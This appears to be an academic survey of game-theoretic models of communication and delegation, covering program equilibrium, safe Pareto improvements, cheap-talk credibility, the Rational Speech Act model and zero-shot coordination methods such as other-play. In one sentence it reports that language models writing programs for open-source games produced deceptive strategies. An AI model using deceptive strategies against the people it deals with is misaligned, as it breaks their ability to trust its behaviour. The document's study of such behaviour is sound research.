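Computers fit the assumption more closely than people do, because a machine executes a program as written, whatever its author meant. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) bases a theory of games on this fact. Players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program can read the text of the others. The players may have conflicting interests, but the literal receiver of each player's instructions is the machine that runs that player's program.

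In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets *a* if both cooperate and *d* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *c* and the cooperator gets *b*, where *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who choose their actions directly both defect. Suppose both instead submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program has identical text and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets *a*. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most *d*. Neither can gain by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium.

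This works only because the machine doesn't reconsider its instructions. A machine that found the two texts identical and then chose the action that was best for its owner would defect, since defecting would earn c instead of a if the other side cooperated, and d instead of b if it did not. If both machines did this, both players would end up with d.

But if each program reads the other as plain text, one extra space makes two otherwise identical programs different, and both sides defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle for this reason. They study programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does, so that programs that act alike get the same treatment.

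Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, draw the same distinction between a program's text and the function it computes. A machine executes a program literally, but an opponent who reads it still has to interpret it. Since no algorithm can determine the behaviour of every possible program from its text, they use language models as approximate interpreters. Each model reads the opponent's code and repeatedly revises its own side's code in response. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, also had language models write programs for such games, and found both cooperative and deceptive strategies.

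Literal execution does not determine which programs the players should submit. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least their threat point, the highest payoff a player can secure when the others try to minimize it. There are usually many such equilibria, and players can fail to coordinate on one.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example with two people whose AI assistants try to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth the reverse, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to agree is worth nothing. If each person expects the other's program to yield to a firm demand, each submits "always my favourite slot", and they never meet, even though both assistants follow their programs exactly.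 DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a program that checks whether the default result is inefficient and, if the other program accepts the change, moves both to a better one, such as slot 3.

### Instructions that misstate what the sender wants

A sender may not be truthful even when the receiver follows instructions literally. Suppose the foreman wants the pressure at 50 and knows that the worker's gauge reads 5 too low. The best instruction is "set it to 45", even though the foreman doesn't want a pressure of 45, because following it brings the actual pressure to 50. Unlike a code, this works even if the worker doesn't know that the foreman is correcting for the gauge.

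*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows how deliberate misstatements could prevent a war. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it, and each appoints a representative to decide what to do. The journal version assumes that the representatives have no conflicting incentives of their own. Each country and its representative are therefore like the foreman and the worker, although the two countries' interests conflict.

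A representative can demand the desert or refrain, and can back this up with the military or send only the country's leader. The four options are DM, RM, DL and RL, where D and R stand for "demand" and "refrain", and M and L for "military" and "leader". The payoffs depend on who uses the military and who demands:

| | Both demand | Only one demands | Both refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the military | −3 each | 2 for the one that demands, 0 for the other | 1 each |
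| Neither uses the military | 1 each | 2 for the one that demands, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Only one uses the military | 5 for the armed country, −5 for the other | same | same |

Each military option is better than either unarmed one, whatever the other side does. If the countries just ask their representatives to do their best, each representative will choose DM or RM. Each would like to demand while the other refrains, but it is unclear who should give way, and if both demand, there is a war.

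The countries can jointly issue different instructions. Each representative may choose only DL or RL, and must evaluate the outcome (DL, DL) as −3 for each side, although it is really worth 1 to each. The other payoffs stay as they are. The representatives now face exactly the numbers in the first row of the table, with DL in place of DM and RL in place of RM. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that they will play the two games the same way, because only the labels differ. The first two columns below follow from that assumption. In each entry, Aliceland's choice and payoff come first.

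| What would have happened by default | Real payoffs with altered instructions | Real payoffs if representatives use real utilities |
|---|---|---|
| DM, DM: −3, −3 | DL, DL: 1, 1 | DL, DL: 1, 1 |
| DM, RM: 2, 0 | DL, RL: 2, 0 | DL, DL: 1, 1 |
| RM, DM: 0, 2 | RL, DL: 0, 2 | DL, DL: 1, 1 |
| RM, RM: 1, 1 | RL, RL: 1, 1 | DL, DL: 1, 1 |

With the altered instructions, neither country does worse in any row, and a dispute without armies replaces the war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that every player is certain to do at least as well as they would by default. The countries can agree to it without estimating how likely each row is.

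The last column shows what happens if the representatives choose between DL and RL but act on their countries' real utilities. DL then yields 1 instead of 0 against DL, and 2 instead of 1 against RL. Both representatives demand, and each country gets 1. A country that would have got 2 by default has lost 1, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The change may still be good on average. In the default game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands with probability ¼, and each country expects (−3 + 3 · 2 + 3 · 0 + 9 · 1)/16 = 0.75, which is less than 1. But a country confident of making the other back down expects 2 and would refuse the deal. The guarantee matters most for persuading such a country.

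If only one representative departs from the instructions, the other side does worse. Suppose Aliceland's representative acts on the real utilities and so always chooses DL. Bobbesia's representative, who expects this and still evaluates (DL, DL) as −3, chooses RL. Aliceland gets 2 and Bobbesia gets 0 every time. Each country would therefore benefit if its own representative secretly didn't take the instructions literally.

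For this reason Oesterheld and Conitzer suppose that something like a contract binds the representatives to their public instructions. Each country's instructions must also depend on the other's. Otherwise one country could send its army against an opponent limited to DL and RL, and get 5 while the other got −5. A program such as "if the other program equals this one, play the altered game; otherwise play DM" removes that incentive. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement has a program equilibrium that implements it, as long as the default gives each player at least their threat point.

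In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) think that a country could convince its rival that its representative really uses the altered utilities only if the way the representative makes decisions were highly transparent. They think such transparency seems out of reach when the people deciding have a stake in the outcome. They replace the altered utilities with promises that an observer can check afterwards. The players first play a "token game", in which they write down and reveal words that have no effect of their own. Before this game, they commit to take particular real actions after each combination of words.

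*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies this to a game of Chicken in which players can also transfer utility. By default, two players who both dare get −9 each, a lone darer gets 5 and the other player 1, and two who swerve get 3 each. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, so nobody concedes voluntarily. In the token game, the players write "dare" or "swerve", and the commitments turn every original payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. For instance, if the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the first really dares, the second really concedes, and the first hands over 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. Every payoff is at least as high as before, and the players face the same strategic problem. Here a binding commitment takes the place of λ, and any other two words would work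 equally well.

Finding the right instructions can be hard even when representatives follow them perfectly literally. The one-person problem is easy with five messages to compare, but an instruction that specifies a whole game has far more variants. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement of the kind used in the desert is NP-complete, even with two players. If the players have m actions in total and l remain after discarding those that are always worse than another, their method takes on the order of mˡ steps. That is 8⁴ = 4,096 for the desert game and about 10³² for a game with 40 actions, of which 20 remain.

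The search becomes much easier if the players can invent token actions and attach any achievable mixture of real outcomes to them. They then only have to check, for each outcome that might occur by default, whether some mixture is better for one player and no worse for the others. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a computer can do this in polynomial time if the players know which outcomes might occur.

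## Rational agents who start from a common language

A receiver can know what words ordinarily mean without following them blindly. In several theories, both agents start with a common language λ and then reason about each other. These theories differ in how far the reasoning goes and in whether it must end in an equilibrium.

Farrell and Rabin assume that the players' language can express anything a sender might want to say, and that the receiver always understands a message but may not believe it. In one of their examples, Sally knows which of two equally likely jobs needs doing. An employer can hire her for job 1, for job 2, or as a manager who picks the job herself. Sally gets 3 as a manager, 2 in the right job and 1 in the wrong one, while the employer gets 3, 5 and −2 in the same cases. In one equilibrium Sally reveals the right job and gets 2. She would rather say "I won't tell you",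 because an employer who doesn't know the right job does best to make her a manager, which yields 3, while choosing a job for her yields an average of ½ · 5 + ½ · (−2) = 1.5. The revealing equilibrium survives only if the employer interprets "I won't tell you" as naming one of the jobs, which Farrell and Rabin find absurd between two speakers of English.

### Credible messages

Joseph Farrell developed this idea into a test in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993). The test considers whether the sender could depart from an equilibrium by saying something new, such as "it really is valve 1". The new message is credible if being believed would make the sender better off than in the equilibrium in every state the message describes, and in no other state. Farrell rejects any equilibrium for which such a message exists. Babbling fails in the valve game, because being believed would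 raise the payoff from 0 to 1 if valve 1 needs turning and lower it from 0 to −2 if another valve does. All 24 codes pass, including both the plain code and the shifted one, because the foreman already gets 1 in every state and no new message could raise that. In some games no equilibrium passes. Lai and Lim (2018) found in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheaptalk games* that people play a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it passes.

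Matthew Rabin's *Communication between rational agents* (1990) defines credible messages without starting from an equilibrium. A message is credible, for example, if being believed gives the sender the highest possible payoff in every state the message describes and the lowest possible payoff in every other state. Rabin also assumes that senders tell the truth when their incentives allow it. "Valve 1 needs turning" meets the condition because, when believed, it earns the sender 1 if true and −2 if false. The sentences for the other valves meet it too. Unlike Farrell's test, the theory therefore favours the plain code over the other 23. Peeters and Potters (1999), in *Sender-Receiver Games*, consider the condition too strict. They argue that players may have reason to send and believe a message that leaves both better off than no communication would, even if the resulting action is not the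 sender's favourite.

### Deleting the perverse strategy

In *Language and Coordination Games*, Lo (2007) builds the common language into the receiver's available strategies. In these games, the sender announces an intention, and then both players act at the same time. One example is the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together. If both go to the opera, the sender gets 2 and the receiver gets 1. If both go to the club, these payoffs are reversed. If they go to different places, both get 0.

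The sender can say "opera" or "club", so the receiver has four strategies. Under Constant Opera and Constant Club, the receiver ignores the message. Under Literal, the receiver goes to the place the sender named, and under Perverse, to the other place. Without a common language, Literal and Perverse differ only in their labels, as the permutation argument implies. Lo assumes that a receiver who expects to learn something from the message expects the words to have their ordinary meaning, and that one who expects to learn nothing treats both words alike. These assumptions rule out only Perverse. If both players understood that the sender was being sarcastic, Lo would keep Perverse and rule out Literal.

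The receiver can still ignore every message at this stage. In a later version of *Language and Coordination Games*, Lo points out that every equilibrium outcome of the ordinary cheap-talk game is also an equilibrium outcome of the game with a language. Any sharper prediction therefore has to come from the players' reasoning.

Lo models that reasoning as the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if another strategy of the same player does at least as well against everything the other player might do, and better against something. The sender's payoffs in the battle of the sexes are:

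| Sender's strategy | Constant Opera | Constant Club | Literal | Perverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "opera", go to the opera | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Say "club", go to the opera | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Say "opera", go to the club | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Say "club", go to the club | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No row dominates another when all four columns are included. Without the last column, saying "club" and going to the opera is never better than saying "opera" and going there, and it is worse against Literal. Saying "opera" and going to the club is dominated in the same way, so the sender drops both lies in the first round.

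The receiver now knows that the sender will go where she says. Literal earns him 1 when she says "opera" and 2 when she says "club". Constant Opera earns him 1 and 0 in those cases, and Constant Club earns him 0 and 2, so both drop out in the second round. In the third round the sender knows that he will follow her, so she chooses the opera, which gives her 2 instead of 1, and the players coordinate on her favourite outcome. For this result, it is enough that the sender does not completely rule out a receiver who responds to the message. Lo does not assume that anybody believes it at the start.

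The same method gives no unique prediction in an investment game. Each player decides whether to invest. If both do, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. A player who invests alone gets −1, and the other gets 1. Once Perverse is gone, the sender's payoffs are:

| Sender's strategy | Always Invest | Never Invest | Literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "invest", invest | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Say "not", invest | 2 | −1 | −1 |
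| Say "invest", don't invest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Say "not", don't invest | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sender wants the receiver to invest whatever she plans to do herself, so saying "invest" weakly dominates saying "not". Once dominated strategies are removed, every sender says "invest", and the receiver learns nothing from the message. His best choice is to invest if he thinks she will invest with probability at least ½, and not to invest otherwise. The sender chooses her action by the same rule, based on how likely she thinks he is to invest. The removal stops after one round, and all four combinations of actions remain possible.

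This result bears on a dispute between Farrell and the game theorist Robert Aumann. Farrell argued that people should believe a message about intentions if it is self-committing, meaning the sender will want to carry it out if the receiver believes it. Aumann also required it to be self-signalling, meaning the sender wants the receiver to believe it only if it is true. "I will invest" is self-committing but not self-signalling. Lo proves that if both conditions hold throughout a game, every surviving outcome is coordinated and gives the sender the payoff she could get by committing to an action in advance. If the sender's preference between the receiver's actions does not depend on her own action, talk may achieve nothing.

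A shared utility guarantees the self-signalling condition, because the receiver's best response to any action of the sender's is also the response the sender likes best. If both investors got −1 whenever only one invested, a sender who planned not to invest would want the receiver not to invest either. She would have no reason to say "invest", and removing dominated strategies would leave both players investing. The uncertainty in Lo's version therefore comes from the players' differing interests.

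In matching pennies, the players' interests are completely opposed. Each player shows heads or tails, and the receiver wins 1 from the sender if the two match and loses 1 if they differ. A sender who shows heads does better to say "tails", since this fools a literal receiver and makes no difference against one who ignores her. The same holds with heads and tails swapped, so the first round removes both honest strategies. Literal always loses against the two that remain, while each constant strategy wins against one of them, so the receiver ignores the message and no information passes.

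The last step depends heavily on the deletion of Perverse. If the sender always says the opposite of what she shows, a receiver who reverses her words wins every time. Lo avoids this by treating a sender who says "heads" and shows tails as conveying nothing. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a sender who expected the receiver to reverse her words would go back to telling the truth, and neither player could settle on a way of using her words.

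With more than two actions, a common language removes many more strategies. In another of Lo's games, a sender and a receiver can each go to the opera, go to the club or stay at home. Each gets 1 if both stay at home, and neither gets anything if only one does. If they go out to different places, the sender gets 4 and the receiver gets 2. If they go to the same place, the sender gets 2 and the receiver gets 4. The sender can recommend "go out, to the opera", "go out, to the club" or "stay at home". Of the receiver's 3³ = 27 strategies, six are possible in Lo's language: three that ignore the message, two that respond only to the difference between going out and staying at home, and one that follows every detail. After three rounds, the receiver understands the whole message but follows only the advice to go out, on which the players' interests agree, and disregards the advice about where.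 Both players get at least 2.

Other theorists also allow the receiver only to accept or ignore the words. In Streb and Torrens's model, the sender has private information, and a receiver who understands the message can trust its literal meaning or disregard it when updating beliefs. In *Believing When Credible*, Schlag and Vida (2020) study equilibria in which the receiver believes the sender whenever possible.

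### Reasoning from the literal reading to an equilibrium

In Blume's theory, the literal reading is only the first step in the sender's reasoning. She first works out her best reply to a receiver who follows λ. She provisionally drops any message that she would not use in any state, and then works out the receiver's best reply to her strategy. She repeats this process until neither strategy changes. Finally, she restores the dropped messages, with responses from the receiver that give her no reason to start using them. Blume calls the result a language equilibrium.

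Two further rules limit arbitrary choices between equally good strategies. A player whose current strategy is still a best reply keeps it, and a sender who is indifferent between strategies uses no more messages than necessary. Without the second rule, a sender with two synonyms might happen to use a different one in each state, and the receiver would learn the state from the choice of word even though both words ordinarily mean the same thing.

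Blume's first example has two equally likely states and three actions. In each entry the sender's payoff comes first:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | −1, 3 | 1, 2 |

The messages m₁, m₂ and m₃ literally ask for a₁, a₂ and a₃. The sender's reasoning goes through three rounds:

| Round | Receiver's response | Sender's best reply | Message dropped |
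|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m₁ → a₁, m₂ → a₂, m₃ → a₃ | m₁ in state 1, m₃ in state 2 | m₂ |
| 2 | m₁ → a₁, m₃ → a₂ | m₁ in both states | m₃ |
| 3 | m₁ → a₃ | m₁ in both states | none |

In round 1, the sender wants a₁ in state 1 and a₃ in state 2, and asks for them. A receiver who works this out takes m₃ as a sign of state 2, where he prefers a₂. The sender would then lose 1 in state 2, so in round 2 she sends m₁ in that state too and gets 0. Now m₁ carries no information. On average a₁ and a₂ would each earn the receiver 1.5, so he chooses a₃, which earns 2. Neither player has a reason to change again, so the sender always asks for a₁ and the receiver always chooses a₃.

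Every equilibrium of this game fails Farrell's test. In each one, the receiver always takes a₃, so the sender gets 1. If the receiver believed the new message "this is state 1", the sender would gain in state 1 (3 instead of 1) and lose in state 2 (0 instead of 1), so the message is credible. Blume proves that a language equilibrium always exists, and in this game it also predicts which words the sender uses.

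Sometimes the process cycles, as reasoning about matching pennies does. Blume then adds the players' best replies to mixtures of the strategies in the cycle and looks for an equilibrium in the enlarged set. In his example of such a cycle, the receiver ends up choosing a safe action whatever the message.

The process is much shorter when the players share a utility. Blume proves that if λ has a message for every action and the players know how each other's messages will be understood, the language equilibrium has the highest possible payoff and the receiver takes every message literally. No sentence in the first valve game means "do nothing", but the proof still works because doing nothing is never the best action in that game. The plain code and a literal reading are already best replies to each other, so the process stops there and never reaches the other 23 codes.

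Uncertainty about the language can make this process waste information even when the players want the same thing. In one of Blume's examples, there are two equally likely states and two actions. The right action gives each player a payoff of 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and the wrong one gives them nothing. The two messages are equally likely to arrive as sent or swapped, and only the receiver learns which has happened. Fully rational players could get an average of 1.5, because the receiver could undo the swap. But a sender who starts by imagining a literal receiver, who doesn't correct for the swap, expects each action half the time whichever message she sends, so she may as well send the same message in both states. The receiver then always chooses the action for state 2, and the average payoff is 1.

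### A slight preference for honesty

Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, meaning and games*, give words a prior meaning through the sender's preferences. Their players prefer honesty when lying would give them the same payoff, but they will lie for any gain, however small.

They apply this to a game of Aumann's, often called the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 8. As in the investment game, each hunter wants the other to choose the riskier option, here stag, whatever he plans to do himself, so Lo's method leaves every outcome possible.

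A preference for honesty does not by itself ensure that the hunters tell the truth and hunt stag. If the language includes a message such as "I promise nothing", both can send it and hunt hare without lying, and neither would gain by changing strategy alone. There can also be equilibria in which both lie. Suppose that each hunter says "hare", then hunts stag if the other also said "hare" and hunts hare after any other message. Both hunt stag and get 9. A hunter who honestly said "stag" would do worse, because the other would then hunt hare.

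Demichelis and Weibull therefore add an evolutionary argument. They imagine a large population of people who meet in pairs, send messages to each other and play the game, and they ask whether a small group with a new strategy could do better than everyone else. The argument has two steps:

- **Some message is always unused.** Suppose people sent every message, including "I promise nothing". That message can never be a lie, so anyone who lied for the same payoff would switch to it, and all the messages would be honest. But then someone who says "stag" and hunts stag would sometimes meet someone who says "hare" and hunts hare, and they would not be making best responses to each other.
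- **A small group can use that message as a secret handshake.** Its members hunt stag when they receive the message and hare otherwise. In a population that hunts hare, they get 7 from outsiders, like everyone else, and 9 from one another.

A group that uses an unused message as a handshake to hunt stag together does better than the rest of the population, so hunting hare is not stable. In other games, the population may punish anyone who sends the unused message. But since nobody sends it, the habit of punishing it can fade without changing anyone's payoff, and then a handshake can succeed. Demichelis and Weibull prove that in symmetric coordination games with one best equilibrium, only that equilibrium's payoff is stable.

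When only one player talks, the process selects the sender's favourite outcome. This agrees with Lo's result for the battle of the sexes, but the selected outcome can be bad for the players on average. In one example, the first equilibrium gives the sender 3 and the receiver 1, and the second gives them 2 and 6. If each player is equally likely to be the sender, players average 2 in the first and 4 in the second, yet the first is the stable one. A small group cannot establish the second by a handshake, because a sender from the group cannot tell whether the receiver belongs to it.

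These results determine which payoffs the players get, but not which words they use to get them. The hunters who say "hare" and hunt stag get the highest payoff, so their way of talking belongs to the stable set. For a similar reason, the shifted code in the valve game survives when lying slightly lowers a player's payoff.

### A few steps of reasoning

The theories of Blume and of Demichelis and Weibull end in an equilibrium. In *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, Crawford (2017) argues that people often have too little experience of a game to have learned an equilibrium, and that the reasoning needed to find one is implausibly complex. In his level-k model, a level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In experiments without communication,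 most people seem to reason at levels 1 to 3, so level 0 is mainly their starting assumption about how the other player behaves.

In games without messages, level 0 usually chooses at random. When one player can talk, Crawford has the level-0 sender favour the truth, which is how the common language enters the model. In the stag hunt, a level-1 receiver believes the sender and hunts stag after "stag" and hare after "hare". A level-1 sender expects the receiver to choose at random, so her expected payoff is (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 from stag and (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5 from hare. She therefore says "hare" and hunts hare. A level-2 sender expects a level-1 receiver to believe her, so she says "stag" and hunts stag for a payoff of 9. A level-2 receiver expects to hear "hare", but hunts stag on hearing "stag", because a sender who expects to be believed has a reason to do what she says. Two players at level 2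 or above therefore hunt stag together. Aumann's objection is weaker here because the players do not begin with matching beliefs about an equilibrium, and a message can change what they expect.

The Rational Speech Act model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, has a similar structure. Its speakers choose better words more often, but don't always choose the best one. Suppose the speaker is equally likely to mean any of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. The speaker can say one word, "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". A literal listener L₀ divides the probability equally among the objects the word describes. After "blue", the blue square and the blue circle each have probability ½, and after "circle", the blue circle has probability 1.

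The speaker wants this listener to identify the right object o, and chooses the word w with probability

S₁(w | o) = L₀(o | w)^α / Σ_w′ L₀(o | w′)^α.

The speaker parameter α measures how strongly the speaker favours informative words. This is the Boltzmann model from the kitchen example, with the logarithm of L₀(o | w) as the payoff and α in place of β. With α = 1, the speaker's probabilities are:

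| Object | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

To refer to the blue circle, the speaker usually says "circle", which identifies it completely. The blue square has no such word. A pragmatic listener L₁ takes this into account. After "blue", the probability of the blue square is

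L₁(blue square | "blue") = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6,

and the probability of the blue circle is 0.4. The listener has drawn an inference that the word "blue" does not express, roughly that the speaker would probably have said "circle" if that had been the object.

The strength of the inference depends much more on α than on the number of rounds. After one round, the probability of the blue square is (1 + 2^α)/(3 + 2^α), which is 0.71 for α = 2 and 0.94 for α = 5. If α stays at 1 and a new speaker reasons about L₁, the probability for the next listener is only 7/11, or about 0.64, and further rounds raise it toward a limit of 2/3. As α grows, the speaker stops using "blue" for the blue circle and the listener can tell all three objects apart, so in this case reasoning from the literal reading does lead to an optimal pair.

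### Why this reasoning does not reach the timing code

In the second valve example, the foreman can say "turn valve 1" or "turn valve 2", either early or late, or stay silent. The timing code, in which speaking late means "add two to the valve number", earns 1, while plain speech earns ½.

Blume's process begins with a literal worker, and the foreman's best reply is plain speech. The foreman needs only one version of each sentence, so if he picks the early versions, the late ones go unused. Plain speech with a literal worker is already an equilibrium, so the process stops after one round.

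Restoring the late sentences does not help. If the worker responded to a late "turn valve 1" by turning valve 3, the foreman would start using it whenever valve 3 needed turning, and plain speech would no longer be an equilibrium. The worker must therefore respond to the restored sentences by turning valve 1, turning valve 2 or doing nothing. Blume's guarantee of the highest payoff doesn't apply because no message literally asks for valve 3 or valve 4. With Farrell's rich language, the foreman could say "turn valve 3" and would not need a code.

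The level-k model leads to the same result. A truthful level-0 foreman speaks plainly, a worker who believes him follows his instructions literally, and a foreman who expects this speaks plainly again, so the behavior is the same at every level.

The noisier speaker of the Rational Speech Act model does not reach the code by accident, even though such a foreman sometimes says "turn valve 1" when valve 3 needs turning. Suppose the foreman chooses each message with probability proportional to exp(αu), where u is the payoff from sending that message to a literal worker. With α = 1, a worker who hears "turn valve 1" assigns probability 0.67 to valve 1, 0.15 each to valves 3 and 4, and 0.03 to valve 2, whether the message comes early or late. Turning valve 1 is still worthwhile, but only just, since it requires a probability of at least 2/3.

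More rounds of reasoning or a different α would not separate early from late. The literal worker treats the two versions of a sentence identically, so they earn the same payoff in every state and the foreman chooses them equally often. The next worker therefore draws the same conclusion from both, and so does every later one. In the example with three objects, reasoning could make "blue" and "circle" more informative because their literal meanings already differed.

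A different common language would change the result. If a notice on the wall defined "late" as "add two", the literal worker would already follow the timing code. The foreman's best reply would be to use it, and Blume's process would stop there with a payoff of 1.

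## Excluding codes that need prior agreement

A common language is one explanation of why two strangers would not use the shifted code. Another, which does not depend on what words mean, is that the foreman and the worker would have to agree on the code in advance, and strangers have had no chance to do that. On this view, a code is objectionable only if it depends on an agreement that the theory leaves unexplained. Agents may be fully rational and may use non-literal signals, but each must be able to work out its own strategy without having met the other.

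### Coordinating without shared labels

In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) studied players with identical preferences who repeatedly face the same coordination problem. Suppose two people each pull one of several identical levers and win a point if they choose the same one. They have no common names for the levers, but after each round both see which levers they pulled.

As Goyal and Janssen (1996) explain in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, the theory allows only "attainable" strategies. A player must treat options alike if nothing yet distinguishes them, and players in indistinguishable positions must use the same strategy. The players then use the best attainable pair of strategies.

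In the first round, each player can only choose at random. With three levers, they match with probability 1/3. If they match, that lever now differs from the other two, so they can pull it again. If they miss, exactly one lever remains that neither has pulled, and both can choose it. Either way, they match in the second round. With ten levers, a miss leaves eight untouched levers, so their best option is to choose at random between the two they have pulled, which succeeds half the time. The history of play distinguishes levers that had no labels. According to Haller and Crawford, players may even choose inferior options early on, hoping to create a useful precedent.

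With only two levers, a precedent is ambiguous. After a match, both players could repeat their choice or both could switch levers, and either rule wins every later round if both follow it. Goyal and Janssen object that the players therefore need a convention for using precedents before a precedent can help them. *Breaking the Symmetry* (Bhaskar, 1997) finds the same problem in games of pure coordination, and shows that a slight conflict of interest often leaves a single best convention. A shared utility can therefore make it harder to settle on a convention.

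### Other-play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) brought the question to machine learning. In zero-shot coordination, designers train their agents separately, and the agents must cooperate the first time they meet. The designers may agree on a general training method, but not on the strategies it produces. The usual method at the time was self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself.

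In the lever game, two agents who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match scores 1 on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1. An agent paired with a separately trained one averages only 1/9, or about 0.11, because the other agent has probably settled on a different lever. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both agents can identify from the scores.

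Other-play finds this lever by changing the training objective. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of the whole game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) explain that one has to consider the whole game here, because comparing strategies in pairs is not enough outside pure coordination games. Self-play maximises the shared utility U(σ, ρ). Other-play maximises

the average, over all symmetries φ, of U(σ, φ(ρ)).

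The agent thus practises with a partner who follows the same plan under randomly permuted labels. A plan to pull a particular one of the nine levers that pay 1 has an average payoff of 1/9, because the permutation is equally likely to send the partner to any of the nine. No symmetry of the game moves the tenth lever, so a plan to pull it always pays 0.9.

Every relabelling of the four sentences is a symmetry of the first valve game, by the permutation argument. The worker therefore trains with a foreman whose code is random, so it does best by ignoring the messages. Other-play excludes all 24 codes, including the plain one.

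### Ties between equally good plans

Hu and colleagues argued that two agents who both use other-play do as well as any shared learning method allows. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that the argument assumes a single best plan. Their counterexample is a two-round game with two levers, where the agents get 1 for matching and −1 for failing to match.

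Both agents have to choose at random in the first round, which is worth 0 on average. If they miss, they choose at random again. If they match, they can both repeat or both switch, and either plan earns 1 in the second round. Each plan is therefore worth ½ in total, and they score equally under other-play. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a miss in the second, for a total of −½. If separate training runs produce the two plans equally often, the average is 0, no better than choosing at random in both rounds. Goyal and Janssen had pointed out this ambiguity 25 years earlier.

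Treutlein and colleagues repair other-play by adding a function that ranks tied plans. They prove that the result is optimal if all designers use the same function. In their experiments, the function was a randomly initialised neural network that both sides generated from the same seed. They consider this unsatisfactory because sharing a seed is another arbitrary agreement. A preference for simple plans, which would favour repeating, seems more acceptable to them. They suggest letting designers share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or seeds, and admit that the boundary between an idea and a detail is vague.

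The choice of symmetries also matters. If one can relabel the levers separately in each round, "the same lever as before" loses its meaning, and the players cannot use a precedent even with ten levers. Treutlein and colleagues note that players under such a rule could never learn the meaning of each other's messages.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) avoids ties in a different way. It starts with a base policy π₀, such as acting at random, and trains a new policy π₁. At every step, the agent interprets all past actions as though π₀ had produced them, but expects everyone to follow π₁ from then on. Let Q(a | h) be the expected payoff of action a after history h under these assumptions. The new policy follows the Boltzmann model with 1/T in place of β, so the probability of a is proportional to exp(Q(a | h)/T).

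For any T above 0, there is exactly one such policy, which can be worked out backwards from the last agent to move. The base policy determines what this agent believes, so the payoff of each action is fixed and the formula gives each action one probability. The agent who moves just before can then calculate its own payoffs, and so on back to the start. Tied actions get equal probabilities, so nobody has to break a tie.

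With a random base policy, an action reveals nothing about why the other agent chose it, though it may still reveal facts directly. Hu and colleagues call such facts grounded information. For example, if the rules of a card game let a player say "this card is green" only when it is true, the card is green even if the player chose the hint at random. Hu and colleagues compare their method with the Rational Speech Act model, whose reasoning starts from a literal listener.

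Designers still have to share the base policy. The method also requires agents to move in turn. If they move at the same time, designers can put the moves in an artificial order, but a different order may produce a different policy.

### The Cat and Dog game

Hu and colleagues tested off-belief learning on a small game, now known as Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, each with probability ½. Bob is behind a barrier and cannot see it. Alice has four options:

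- She can turn on a light on Bob's side for free.
- She can leave the light off for free.
- She can remove the barrier, which costs 5 and lets Bob see the animal.
- She can end the game for a payoff of 1.

If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or give up, which earns 0.5. Both players receive the same total.

The two best codes use the light and earn 10, with "on" meaning cat in one and dog in the other. If Alice and Bob pick between them independently, they average 0, so Bob does slightly better by ignoring the light and giving up. Removing the barrier always earns 10 − 5 = 5.

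| Method | Alice's choice | Payoff with a separately trained Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Signals with the light | 10 or −10 |
| Best response to a random partner | Ends the game | 1 |
| Other-play | Removes the barrier | 5 |
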